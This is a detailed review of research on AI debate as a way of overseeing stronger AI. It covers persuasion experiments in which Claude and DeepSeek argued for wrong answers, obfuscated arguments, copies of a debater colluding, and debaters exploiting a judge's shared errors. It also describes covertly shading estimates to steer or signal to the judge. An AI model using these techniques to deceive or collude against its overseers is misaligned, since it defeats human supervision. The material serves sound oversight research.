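People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans when arguing for either correct or incorrect answers, and the gap was wider for incorrect ones. The last column, which matters most for debate, shows that an adviser who lied half the time left people no more accurate than they were with no adviser, because the harm from the lies cancelled the benefit of the truths.

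A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, had similar results. People's accuracy was 83.6% when DeepSeek steered them to the truth, 57.8% when it steered them to the falsehood and 75.3% when they worked alone. DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive overall than the paid humans in the first study, but it was better at deceiving people.

Quiz takers learned something about their partners. Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost roughly one point of that lead with each question. Most of the decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Some people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. They went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before that experience and 60.5% afterwards, while a similar experience with a human persuader made no difference. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that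 catching an AI in a lie gives some protection to a judge who deals with it repeatedly. A judge would rarely get the chance to catch a deceiver that lies on only one question in a thousand.

### An honest opponent and a few facts to check

A small experiment with fictional worlds adds an honest opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 invented three continents, each with a page of history and politics, and wrote 106 questions about them that each required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the page and argued over three rounds, one for the right answer and one for a plausible wrong one. Like most of the other debaters, they were assigned their sides.

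The judge could not read the page, but in most versions it could pick statements from the debate and have another copy of the 70B model check whether the page supported them. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
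| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Without any checks, the larger judge was wrong in only about 6 of 318 debates, whereas people steered by a deceptive Claude were wrong 45% of the time. The honest opponent may not explain the whole difference, because the two experiments used different judges, questions and liars. The fictional-worlds experiment also had no condition in which a liar argued unopposed, and did not measure how often the judge could pick the right answer without a debate.

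The dishonest debater was probably weak as well. In one round quoted in the author's write-up, on whether a blockade had helped or hurt a country's economy, it accepted its opponent's two main facts but called one misleading and the other a temporary setback. It also argued that iron was a poor substitute for bronze and doubted that the country had become self-sufficient, but offered little evidence. The right answer also came with figures for trade and industry, while the wrong one had none, so a judge who preferred detail would have chosen correctly. The author suggests that Llama 70B may be too weak to construct arguments that are convincing and subtly wrong.

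More surprisingly, a few checks made the judges worse. The larger judge's errors rose from about 6 to 28 with a single check. The smaller judge's errors rose less clearly, and the increase after one check could easily be due to chance.

The author read the debates in which checking had led the judge to a wrong verdict, and found that two mistakes accounted for them. In the first, the judge checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater and got a "no". For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the checker answered "no" when it should have said "not addressed". The first mistake caused about 60% of the larger judge's new errors. The second caused about 80% of the smaller judge's. In these, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the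 dishonest debater and concluded that the rest of that debater's case was sound.

Better checking would prevent the first mistake. A deliberate deceiver could exploit the second by filling a false case with accurate statements and hoping the judge would check those. The verified quotations in Khan's experiments carried less of this risk, because the software checked every quotation from both sides and the judge did not have to choose which to check. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no errors, though in only 39 debates.

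The results are less encouraging when the deceiver's work is a whole research project. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza et al., 2026) found that debate added little to a lone judge's ability to spot sabotage.

### When skill is unequal

A deceiver may be much more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well debate would work in that case. They used 13 models, from a small Llama to a version of GPT-4o, both as judges and as debaters with assigned sides. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, then compared these with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers.

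On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges. As debaters, they were no better at getting a judge to choose the wrong answer, presumably because their opponents were also more capable. Results were similar on two of the other three question sets, and on the third, more capable models weren't much better in either role.

Engels and colleagues used these trends to project debate's success rate across a gap of 400 points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one. Even with the best chain length, the projected rate was 51.7%, and it fell towards 50% as the gap grew.

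In three other games, such as finding a hidden flaw in a program, the projected rates were between 9.4% and 13.5%. Debate looks far better only because a judge can be right half the time by guessing, and the projected rate for debate was 1.7 points above that.

The projection to a 400-point gap is shaky because the models tested were at most 274 points apart. The underlying trend is also less alarming than the headline figure, because it shows that weak models judge badly but gives no sign that more capable models deceive better when an equal opposes them.

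That qualification matters, because a deceiver may also be more capable than its opponent. The Elo formula gives a rough idea of the cost. If a judge is right 80% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, the odds in favour of the truth are 4 to 1, and having the true side is worth

400 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 241 points.

A dishonest debater with a lead of 241 points would therefore win half its debates. If the judge were right 90% of the time when the debaters were equally skilled, the dishonest debater would need a lead of about 382 points to win half. These figures assume that the effects of skill and truth add together, which nobody has checked for large differences in skill. Khan and colleagues did find that the advantage of arguing the true side was greater for more persuasive debaters.

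Developers can avoid the problem by having a system debate a copy of itself, but if the system is a committed deceiver, the copy will be one too.

### Two deceivers on the same side

Two such copies could cooperate, with one arguing for the falsehood and the other raising weak objections or conceding. The judge would see what looked like a debate but would have no honest expert to rely on. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might do this, but put it outside the scope of their work.

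Debate's zero-sum reward is supposed to keep a critic from staying silent about a solver's false answer, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) includes that reward in its definition of debate. Suppose the judge would accept the false answer with probability 0.8 if the critic stays silent and 0.3 if the critic exposes the error. The critic's expected reward is then 0.2 for silence and 0.7 for exposing the error. The solver could make up the difference from the debate's reward only by giving up its own gain.

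The debaters might instead take turns losing. Each would still win half the time, so neither would be worse off on average. But training should undermine this arrangement. Kenton and colleagues' method compares several critiques of the same solution, so any critique that broke the agreement would score higher than the others, and the model would become more likely to break it again.

All this assumes that the debaters care about nothing but reward, or at least that reward controls what they do. Suppose each also values a false verdict at *w*, where winning the whole reward for a debate is worth 1. If the judge accepts the false answer with probability *p*, the critic's total payoff is

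(1 − *p*) + *wp* = 1 + (*w* − 1)*p*.

When *w* is less than 1, the critic does best by making *p* as small as possible, so it exposes the error. When *w* is greater than 1, it does best by helping the solver. The rewards still add up to a constant, but the game the debaters are actually playing is no longer zero-sum. A developer can set the rewards but cannot directly set *w*.

The debates in which Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead came closest to testing this. The solver was told to get a wrong answer accepted and the critic was told to support wrong answers, so each could have followed its instructions by helping the other. This cooperation failed under training because the solver went back to giving right answers. But the solver did the same when it had no critic, so the zero-sum reward may not have been the cause. Right answers won more votes, and neither player had any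 stake in the deception beyond its instructions.

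## Can a liar build an argument that nobody can refute in time?

A dishonest consultant succeeds by hiding evidence from the judge, but a dishonest debater may be able to win even when the whole argument is visible, if it is too long for an honest opponent to find the error in time. The original theory of debate excluded this possibility because it assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

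### Debaters with unlimited time

Irving and colleagues illustrated the ideal case with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to count them all. Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob points to a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this with that half until only one number is left, which the judge can test.

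| Range | Alice's counts for its two halves | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too, so Bob always has a wrong count to dispute. If she had told the truth, he would have had none. Each round halves the range, so 40 rounds are enough to narrow about a trillion numbers down to the one the judge tests.

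Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited. A judge who has the same time but hears only one expert can settle problems in NP, whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. Computer scientists believe that NP is a much smaller class than PSPACE.

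The theorem assumes perfect play, so Bob must know which half of the count is wrong. For very large ranges, even the fastest known way of counting primes is far too slow. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to handle all of PSPACE.

### Evasions in human debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Free-form debates did not work reliably even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

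The team kept looking for ways to cheat and changing the rules to prevent them. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed the results, including these:

| Dishonest debater's trick | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and changing the subject | Each round takes up one disputed claim from the round before, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
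| Making true statements that mislead when put together | The opponent can dispute whether the statements support the answer |
| Using a phrase with two meanings | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returning to the same question forever | A debater pays a little of its score to choose what comes next |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty when 98% is justified | The scoring rewards accurate probabilities |

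In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. The argument used "displacement" ambiguously. If it means the displacement of the ice alone, it does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. The water would spill if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but that total doesn't increase. When a step was attacked, the debater used whichever meaning supported that step.

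Under the new rule, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater, saved at the time of the statement, what "the iceberg" means. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent will attack, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting the original. People cannot be copied, so the researchers proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate should answer instead.

They published no accuracy figures for the new rules, so the evidence that the rules work is mainly their own experience of the debates. They also found a trick they could not prevent.

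### One false step in a hundred

Barnes ran into this problem while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirted further. When she took the honest side, she could not say where that argument went wrong.

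Barnes and Christiano use the term *obfuscated argument* for a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate with the effort available. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with 100 plausible steps, one of which is false. The opponent has time to check five and doesn't know where to look, so they will find the error 5% of the time. Otherwise the liar wins. To find the error half the time, the opponent would have to check 50 steps.

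The liar doesn't need to know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. A debater who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which assertion to attack. Splitting each assertion in the same way gives four claims, still with only one false, and seven rounds in total give 128.

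The honest opponent can of course object that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose the judge thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step in 100, then checks five steps at random and finds them all true. This always happens with a sound argument and happens 95% of the time with a flawed one. The probability that the argument is sound therefore rises only from 50% to

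1 ÷ (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%.

If the judge accepts the objection, anyone can defeat a long argument for a true answer, so the debate lacks *completeness*, the property that debaters can successfully defend true claims. If the judge rejects the objection, the debate lacks *soundness*, the property that debaters can defeat false claims.

Sometimes a judge could tell the two cases apart. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody knows its prime factors. A liar can claim that it has none below some number X and none above X, and the opponent cannot say which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this would work for long. The honest debater could explain that finding the factors is far harder than finding a mistake in the proof behind the test, so the failure to find a mistake is much stronger evidence for the proof than the failure to find factors is for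 the liar's claims.

The researchers saw no such difference in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and fragile. A partial outline of one honest argument had about 30 claims, and a partial outline of another had more than 20. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. They give examples but no success rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Their work is good evidence that the problem is real, but it doesn't show how often a liar would succeed.

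### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to allow only arguments the opponent has time to read in full. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step in terms that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the example above, Bob would check all 100 steps instead of five.

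They proved that the honest debater can win with work that grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed can stay the same as the argument gets longer.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because she thinks it has a serious flaw, and estimates that 75% of people would agree. If Bob objects, human raters judge only that flaw. Alice wins if the share of raters who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

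Small errors in such estimates could add up over thousands of steps. The theorem therefore uses a number *K* to bound how sensitive the conclusion is to people's answers. If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the conclusion's probability changes by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K*, so the method saves effort only when the conclusion is not too sensitive.

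The main limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument. For a large program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of code works. Barnes and Christiano had already pointed out that if debaters can write out their whole arguments, an AI model trained to imitate a human checker could simply read both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do at least have a real person check the disputed step. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies ways of checking similar problems with a single expert and no opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left the problem of obfuscation open for arguments too long to write out.

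### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to long arguments but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability matches her answer.
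2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and lists sub-claims that would settle the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Software calculates what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
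5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that sub-claim in place of the original.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the same scoring compares the verdict with Bob's probability.

Suppose Alice offers her 100 steps and neither debater knows which is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. This fits his view that her conclusion is false, so she gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. She then picks one step for the judge and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01, and if it is false, she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

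0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying that 99% is too high gives the same average. She can do better only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares Bob to someone reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer can say where they are.

Now suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same probabilities. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his probability for each step is off by only 0.01, so Alice can gain only 0.01 by exposing him. To prevent this, the protocol requires an honest argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ × ε.

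For a chain of 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can overturn the conclusion. If eight of 12 trials found a drug effective, two of those eight would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most did. Bob can spread those two errors evenly over the eight trials, but his probabilities will then be off by a quarter, so ρ is 4. Alice can pick any of the eight and have him penalized for an error much larger than 1%.

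Rewards grow by a factor of ρ from each round to the next, so that catching Bob late makes up for Alice's earlier losses. The paper proves two things:

- If Alice answers correctly, her argument is stable and she knows the truth of every sub-claim, she can secure a minimum average reward against any Bob, however powerful.
- Whatever Alice does, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 90% of the time, she gets at most about 90% of it.

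Alice therefore does best by answering nearly every question correctly, if she commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The second result doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument prevents the honest side from winning but doesn't help a liar. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. The definition above comes from the corrected version of July 2026.

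The guarantee is about averages, so individual debates can still end in the wrong verdict. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems.

Finding a suitable Bob may also be hard. The proof shows that he exists, but he is constructed using the true answers, so a developer would have to find him by training. The bound on his work grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a round, so Alice would have to spread her 100 steps over several rounds. In a discussion of the 2025 account, Irving said the result requires Bob to know what Alice knows, so it would not hold if she were a much stronger model.

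Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both players, using language models with one to eight billion parameters and reading questions from QuALITY. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. Its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are hard to learn by ordinary training, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But the models were small and the debates shallow, so the experiment can't rule out scale as the explanation. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments.

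### Arguments that are too fragile

A long mathematical proof is unstable because one false step invalidates it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write proofs in Lean, so that a computer can check them, and keep the estimates for less exact claims. Contracts can be just as fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas. A narrow majority is fragile too. In an example from Li and colleagues, 50 of 99 papers support a claim, so a single bad paper among the 50 overturns the majority.

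Short chains cause less trouble, since ρ is only 3 for three necessary steps, but repeating them creates difficulty. If every claim depends on two others, both necessary, ρ is 2 and seven rounds lead to 128 basic claims. Training would need on the order of ρ⁷ debates to produce a useful signal, which is also 128, so debate is no more efficient than checking every basic claim. If every claim instead has three true supports and any two are enough, ρ is 1.5. Seven rounds then cover 2,187 basic claims, but ρ⁷ is only about 17.

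The physics arguments that exposed the problem seem to be among the fragile ones. In the same online discussion, Barnes wrote that the new protocol does not solve her original examples, although she thought the honest debaters might have found more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why she did not see the result as a bigger advance, given that obfuscation now threatened only completeness. She replied that this had always been the problem. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore many honest arguments too. The protocol improves on that by accepting the stable ones, so its value depends on how many true answers have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work does not settle this.

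Once the debaters agree on how an argument's sub-claims combine, anyone can recognise some unstable arguments by counting how many sub-claims would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. It is harder to tell whether the sub-claims really do combine that way. For example, twelve trials that relied on the same faulty data are little better than one, so a majority of them would settle nothing. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could accurately say whether they are independent, but leave the question open. Barnes's debates had exposed obfuscated arguments, but Irving said in the discussion that follow-on experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect them.

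## Can the rules make honesty the best strategy for every expert?

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate assumes that Alice commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his. In real training, neither commits because both keep changing. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 doesn't need this assumption. Under its conditions, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the opponent does.

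### What "best strategy" can mean

Suppose Alice argues that a regulator should approve a drug. She can tell the truth, lie about the benefits or lie about the side effects, and Bob has time to check only one of the two topics. The table shows how often Alice wins; Bob wins the rest of the time.

| Alice's strategy | Bob checks benefits | Bob checks side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 80% | 80% |
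| Lies about benefits | 10% | 95% |
| Lies about side effects | 95% | 10% |

This game has a Nash equilibrium in which Alice tells the truth and Bob tosses a coin to decide what to check. Either lie would then win only 52.5% of the time, and Bob can't improve his chances while Alice is honest. But a game can have several equilibria. If another lie won 80% of the time whatever Bob checked, Alice telling that lie could also be an equilibrium, and she would have no incentive to switch to the truth.

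Alice also tells the truth in the Stackelberg equilibrium. If she committed to a lie, Bob would check the right topic and she would win only 10% of the time.

Honesty isn't a dominant strategy in this game. If Bob always checks benefits, an expert who lies about side effects wins 95% of the time, compared with 80% for one who tells the truth. For honesty to be dominant, it would have to win at least 95% of the time in both columns.

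The difference matters in training because each debater learns from the opponent it currently faces. If Bob mostly checks benefits, training rewards Alice for lying about side effects. Bob then learns to check side effects, so Alice moves her lies back to benefits. This cycle can continue for a long time, and the developer may stop training at a point when lying is rewarded. When honesty is dominant, Alice never gets a lower reward by telling the truth, even against a badly trained Bob.

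Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to reach in training than Stackelberg equilibria, but they report no training experiments. Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate and failed, which fits this expectation, although they may have failed because their models were small.

### A random check in place of a refutation

Before a debate under the new protocol, everyone agrees on how sub-claims will combine into a conclusion, such as by majority. They also set a limit on how sensitive a conclusion may be to errors in its sub-claims. The debate then runs as follows:

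1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her answer into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If these don't add up to her answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is. If it is over the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation.
5. Alice defends what she said about that sub-claim in the same way, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of levels.
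6. The judge answers the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Bob never has to know which sub-claim is false. In the prime-counting debate of 2018 he did, and obfuscated arguments exploit exactly that requirement.

Li and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 600 papers, and Alice reports that 400 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 300 do, so she misreported at least 100 of the 400. If Bob draws one of those 400 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she lied about.

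Landing on a lie doesn't end the debate, because the judge may not be able to assess a whole paper. Alice must now defend the false sub-claim with sub-claims of its own. They can't all be accurate, since accurate ones would lead to the true answer under the agreed rule, so she has to lie again. If each level has the same two-thirds structure, Bob's chance of still being on a lie after three levels is

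1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

If he draws a true sub-claim at any point, Alice can be truthful from then on and win that run. The developer therefore repeats the debate. Over 300 runs, the chance of catching her at least once is 1 − (63/64)³⁰⁰, or about 99%. The judge answers 300 questions, instead of the 600³, or 216 million, needed to check every basic claim in the full argument.

An honest Alice with the right answer wins every run, so no other strategy can beat hers. But she gains little from honesty in a single run. A liar may win 63 runs out of 64, so telling the truth raises the average reward by less than two percentage points. The incentive becomes strong only if Alice has to win all 300 runs to earn anything.

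Drawing at random is almost a dominant strategy for Bob. If he knew where the lie was, he would do better to go straight to it. But with enough runs, drawing at random beats any lying Alice almost every time, so he has almost nothing to gain from another strategy.

When Alice's claim rests on 50 of 99 papers, one bad paper overturns the majority. Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of drawing that paper, and if the argument has three such levels, his chance falls to 1 in 125,000. He would then need about 576,000 runs to catch her with 99% probability. The protocol rules out such arguments at step 3, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers do support her.

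### Measuring sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity from theoretical computer science. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims whose answers would reverse the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Give each block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have weights adding up to at most 1. The *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, is the largest total weight these rules allow:

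ρ = max Σ *w*(*B*).

Alice's 400 supporters out of 600 divide into four separate groups of 100, and reversing any one group removes the majority. Each group can have a weight of 1, so ρ is 4. With 50 supporters out of 99, each supporting paper is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ is 50. Fractional weights matter when blocks overlap. If a claim has three true supports and needs any two, every pair of supports is a sensitive block. Each support belongs to two pairs, so each pair can have a weight of only one half, and ρ is 1.5. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate gives the same values because the two definitions are equivalent.

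To choose his probabilities, Bob assigns a weight to each sub-claim so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1 and the total of all the weights is as small as possible. That smallest total is also ρ, because this calculation is the dual of the previous one. He draws each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies form a sensitive block, so he draws one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 400 papers has a weight of 1/100 and a 1 in 400 chance of being drawn.

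Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better with a judge who only answers questions. Suppose an argument has *d* levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, and its basic claims are all different. Anyone who wants to decide correctly with probability 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false, must put at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ*ᵈ*

questions to the judge. For the three-level example and a 1% error rate, that is 63 questions. The protocol uses about 300, so a perfect replacement could be at most about five times cheaper.

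This is because, for any plan for questioning the judge, some sensitive block contains few of the questions the plan is likely to ask. Reversing the judge's answers within that block reverses the conclusion, but the person following the plan will usually still hear the same answers. Neither seeing the whole argument nor having an honest Bob helps them.

The bound applies only if the judge is a black box. A protocol that used known structure in human judgement might beat it, as interactive proofs in mathematics do by exploiting the structure of the calculation. Li and colleagues doubt that those methods would carry over to human judges, because someone would in effect have to read the code behind a person's judgement. They also suggest making more use of Bob's ability to solve the problems.

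### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the judge is always right about the final sub-claim. If the judge is instead wrong at random 1% of the time, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 300 runs. The developer could allow her a few losses. In 300 runs she would lose 3 on average, while a liar in the three-level example would lose about 8, so a few thousand runs would be enough to tell them apart reliably.

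Repetition doesn't help if the judge always gets the same questions wrong. Alice chooses how to split each claim, so a dishonest Alice could choose a split that leads to those questions. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic found weaknesses in its judge that it could exploit on almost every problem. They caution that results in mathematics may differ from results on questions about values or questions without a clearly correct answer.

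In May 2025, Irving proposed a way to deal with such errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose up to that fraction of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes. If Alice can still win, her case doesn't depend on a few mistaken answers, because Bob could have corrupted the ones that would hurt her most. When both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if her answer has an argument that survives errors on any ε fraction of questions.

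Bob can't list every question he would choose, so the developer saves a copy of him, named Cliff, before the arguments begin. Whenever a question for the judge comes up, Cliff says whether Bob may overwrite the answer. The developer also asks Cliff about a random sample of questions, to check that he isn't claiming more than his share.

The result depends on which questions the fraction refers to. A judge might be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions people ordinarily ask. But if trained debaters steered every debate towards the questions the judge gets wrong, it could be wrong in nearly every debate. The developer can see which questions the debaters produce, but still has to find out how often the judge is wrong about them.

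Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, objected that no experiment could establish ε, because many of the questions people want the judge to answer have no known answers. One response was that larger teams of experts, with more time, could produce better answers to a sample of questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. Neither response fully answers the objection, because a larger team may make the same mistakes as the judge, and the largest ε that still allows useful progress may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

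In a discouraging example from the same discussion, Alice and Bob debate whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob could overwrite all the relevant answers, and Alice could not defend even a true answer unless she had a proof that didn't need the judge.

### Would a jury help?

Replacing the judge with a jury should reduce mistakes that vary from one judge to another. According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce this danger. They also warned that jurors with the same biases would repeat the same errors.

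Shared errors can make a majority vote much less accurate. If seven judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 87% of the time. Yang and colleagues use a model in which some questions are harder for all the judges, so their errors are correlated. If the judges' average accuracy is *p* and the correlation between them is *r*, each judge's chance of being right varies across questions according to a beta distribution with parameters *p*(1/*r* − 1) and (1 − *p*)(1/*r* − 1). At a correlation of 0.5, the majority of the same seven judges is right only 72% of the time, barely better than one judge. When Yang and colleagues enlarged juries made up of copies of one model, accuracy hardly changed.

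A developer who relies on disagreement among the judges to reveal their mistakes will miss the errors that all of them share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a shared error shifts the average score without causing any disagreement. A debater trained against the jury has a strong incentive to look for these errors, because they win the most votes.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) concludes that using more varied judges does not restore reliable supervision when a plausible answer is easier to find than to check. It proposes that a judge commit to its own answer before using the expert's. This can work only if the judge can produce a good answer, and a judge who needs a debate often can't. The paper's evidence comes from judges who heard no opponent, so a critic might expose some of the errors they missed.

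In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion helped mixed panels of AI judges but not panels of identical ones, which modestly supports using diverse panels. However, their debaters argued for statements the researchers had written, so the results show how panels handle typical claims. A jury used in training would face claims that a debater had chosen because the jury was likely to get them wrong.

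### Winning honestly and steering the judge

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is. She could prove this in many ways, but she chooses evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. She wins with accurate evidence, and the judge also forms a view about maintenance that nobody debated. Her opponent, Bob, is rewarded based on the verdict, so he has little reason to object.

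Holland and colleagues analyse one version of this in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice estimates a probability at each step of a long argument. Honest estimates vary slightly by chance, so the rules have to tolerate small discrepancies. Alice can use that tolerance to shade every estimate upwards if some hidden fact is true and downwards if it is false. Each change is too small for Bob to challenge, but together they can reveal the fact to anyone who studies the transcript. If she shades each estimate by Δ over *T* steps, the information she passes on grows at least in proportion to Δ² × *T* until the fact is fully revealed. Her chance of winning stays almost the same if Δ is small enough.

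How small Δ must be depends on *K*, the argument's sensitivity to individual answers. When *K* is 1, Δ has to be below 1/2,400. At that size, Δ² × *T* reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps, so this trick needs an extremely long debate. In the bridge example, one well-chosen photograph of a rusted bolt might be enough. The theorem therefore covers a much narrower form of steering than the one that makes the problem worrying.

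It also measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden fact, whether or not the judge is misled. If Alice tipped off the judge about a real maintenance failure, she would score as highly as an Alice with worse motives. Holland and colleagues mention measuring instead how far the judge's beliefs move towards a target the debater has chosen, which is closer to manipulation, but they prove nothing about it.

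Their remedy lets Bob object when Alice's recent estimates lean in one direction on average. Averaging exposes a steady lean because chance errors tend to cancel out. In the example above, Bob has to look at the last 256 steps to catch a shading of 1/2,400. Alice still wins at least 60% of debates over true claims if she doesn't shade her estimates, but less than 1% if she does. The remedy gives the judge more to check. The proof covers only a steady lean, so an Alice who kept reversing the direction of her shading according to a prearranged code might still escape detection.

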